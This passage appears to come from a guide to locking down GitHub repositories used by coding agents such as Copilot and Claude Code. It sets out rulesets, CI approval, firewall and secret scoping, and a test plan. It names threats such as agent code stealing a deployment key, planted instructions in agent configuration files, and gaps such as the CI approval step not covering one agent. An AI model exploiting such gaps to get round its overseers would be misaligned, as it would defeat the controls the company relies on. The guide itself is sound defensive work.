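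| Ruleset on main: link check and build must pass | Mistakes | A dead link on someone else's site can delay an unrelated change |
| Approval before CI runs: off | None, since this gives up a safeguard against misuse of CI | Code that nobody has read can run and request a token with write access |
| No access to the organisation's shared secrets | Theft of a key through CI | Someone has to choose the repositories for each shared secret |
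| GitHub-hosted runners only | Code in CI reaching the company's internal systems | CI can't use internal services |
| Firewall: on | Leaks from the agent's session | Some downloads fail until someone allows the address |
| Code owners for `.github/` and the instruction files | Planted instructions that would affect later sessions | The platform team has to review small changes |

Whether to turn approval off depends on the rest of the table. If Copilot edits a workflow to request a write token, the ruleset still protects main, and damage to another branch of the manual is easy to repair. An administrator should also make sure workflows can't approve pull requests in this repository. Otherwise, an edited workflow might supply the one approval that main requires.

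In return, Copilot can push a correction, detect that the change broke a link, and fix it before anyone at the company opens the pull request. Automations need no setting here because GitHub doesn't offer them in public repositories.

This configuration is safe only while CI has nothing worth stealing. If a colleague later wants to add a publishing key so that corrections appear immediately, they should turn approval back on first. They may not know that, so a comment in the workflow file would help.

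### The payments repository

Both Copilot and Claude Code on the web work in the payments repository, where the deployment key is the main thing to protect.

| Setting | Threat it addresses | Cost |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Approval before CI runs: on, with a nightly check of the setting | Theft of a key by code that Copilot wrote | Tests wait for a person after each push |
| Deployment key available only to runs on main | Theft of the key by any agent's code | Someone has to rewrite the deployment workflow, and tests can't use the key |
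| Ruleset on main and `release/*`: one approval, which lapses after new commits | Mistakes, planted instructions and insiders | Reviewers may have to approve the same change several times |
| Ruleset on `v*` tags: only release managers can create them | An agent publishing a version under a developer's account | Releases wait for a manager |
| Emergency accounts alone on the bypass list for main and `release/*` | An agent inheriting an administrator's exemption | Additional accounts to manage and protect |
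| Code owners for `.github/` and the agents' configuration files | Planted instructions and unapproved tools | The platform team may become a bottleneck |
| Copilot's code review approvals: off | Code that no person has read | Routine updates need a colleague's time |
| Automations: off | Planted text that nobody reads before a run starts | No nightly repairs, possibly in the organisation's other repositories too |
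| Firewall: on, with a list that only the organisation can change | Leaks of code and secrets | Developers have to ask for each new address |
| Runner: locked to GitHub-hosted machines | The agent reaching internal systems | The agent can't use the company's test database |

Requiring people to approve CI runs delays the tests, which is a bigger drawback than the time spent on approvals. Suppose Copilot opens 20 pull requests a month and pushes to each four times. If each check takes two minutes, the 80 approvals would take the team only 160 minutes a month.

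The approval step doesn't cover Claude Code on the web, so the company has to rely there on the rule that limits the deployment key to runs on main. If the company can't set up that rule soon, it should probably keep Claude Code on the web out of this repository until it does. Claude can still push to Ben's feature branch, a risk the company accepts so that Ana can keep working on the branch.

Turning automations off is the most debatable choice in the table. A team with many failing tests might reasonably allow them, as long as triggers still require write access and CI approval stays on. But only an automation's creator can see it on GitHub, which is a poor fit for a repository that handles money.

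### Rules that block an agent by accident

A rule written for people can stop an agent from doing ordinary work. GitHub says that Copilot can sign its commits but may not be able to follow rules that restrict commit metadata, such as a commit's message or its author's email address.

A rule could require every commit in the payments repository to come from an address at the company's domain. GitHub would then reject Copilot's push, even if the refund fix were perfect, because Copilot is the author of its own commits. If every message had to start with a ticket number such as `PAY-212`, Copilot might comply only if Ana mentioned the number. A rule that let only one team create branches could stop the task even earlier.

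The company should move the metadata rule to a separate ruleset and add Copilot to the bypass list only there. Adding Copilot to the existing ruleset's bypass list would also exempt it from any review that ruleset requires. Once Copilot is exempt from the metadata rule, a search for ticket numbers will miss some of its commits, though the pull request can still include the number.

The firewall can cause similar confusion. If the project downloads a package from an address that isn't on the list, Copilot's tests fail for a reason unrelated to its code. An administrator can fix this by allowing that one address, which keeps the protection against leaks that turning off the whole firewall would remove.

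### A short test

An administrator can test the configuration in about an hour on a private copy of the payments repository with the same settings and rulesets. The copy should contain a dummy deployment key, and its workflows shouldn't deploy or publish anything, in case a limit fails.

1. Read the settings of both repositories through GitHub's API. In both, workflow approval, the firewall and the write-access requirement for triggers should be `true`, and automations should be `false`.
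2. Have Ana ask Copilot to change one word in a test. Its push should succeed, and CI should wait for approval. If the push fails, fix that first, because otherwise a broken connection could look like a working limit.
3. Have Ana approve the CI run and then the pull request, and mark it ready for review. Once the tests pass, GitHub should still block the merge until Ben approves.
4. Ask Copilot to edit `AGENTS.md`, and have someone outside the platform team approve the change. GitHub should still block the merge.
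5. From each account that people connect to an agent, use Git directly to push a commit to main and to `release/test`, and to create the tag `v0.0.1`. GitHub should reject all three attempts, except the tag if the account belongs to a release manager.
6. On an ordinary branch, edit a workflow so that it tries to use the dummy key. The run should fail to get it.

A person does the fifth step because a model might decline to push to main. If GitHub accepts the push from Ana's account but rejects it from Ben's, the bypass list is the first place to look.

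The administrator should repeat the test when the company adds an agent, changes a ruleset or gives someone administrator rights. Between tests, the administrator can look for unexpected activity on the enterprise's agents page. This page shows all cloud agent sessions from the last 24 hours, according to GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026).
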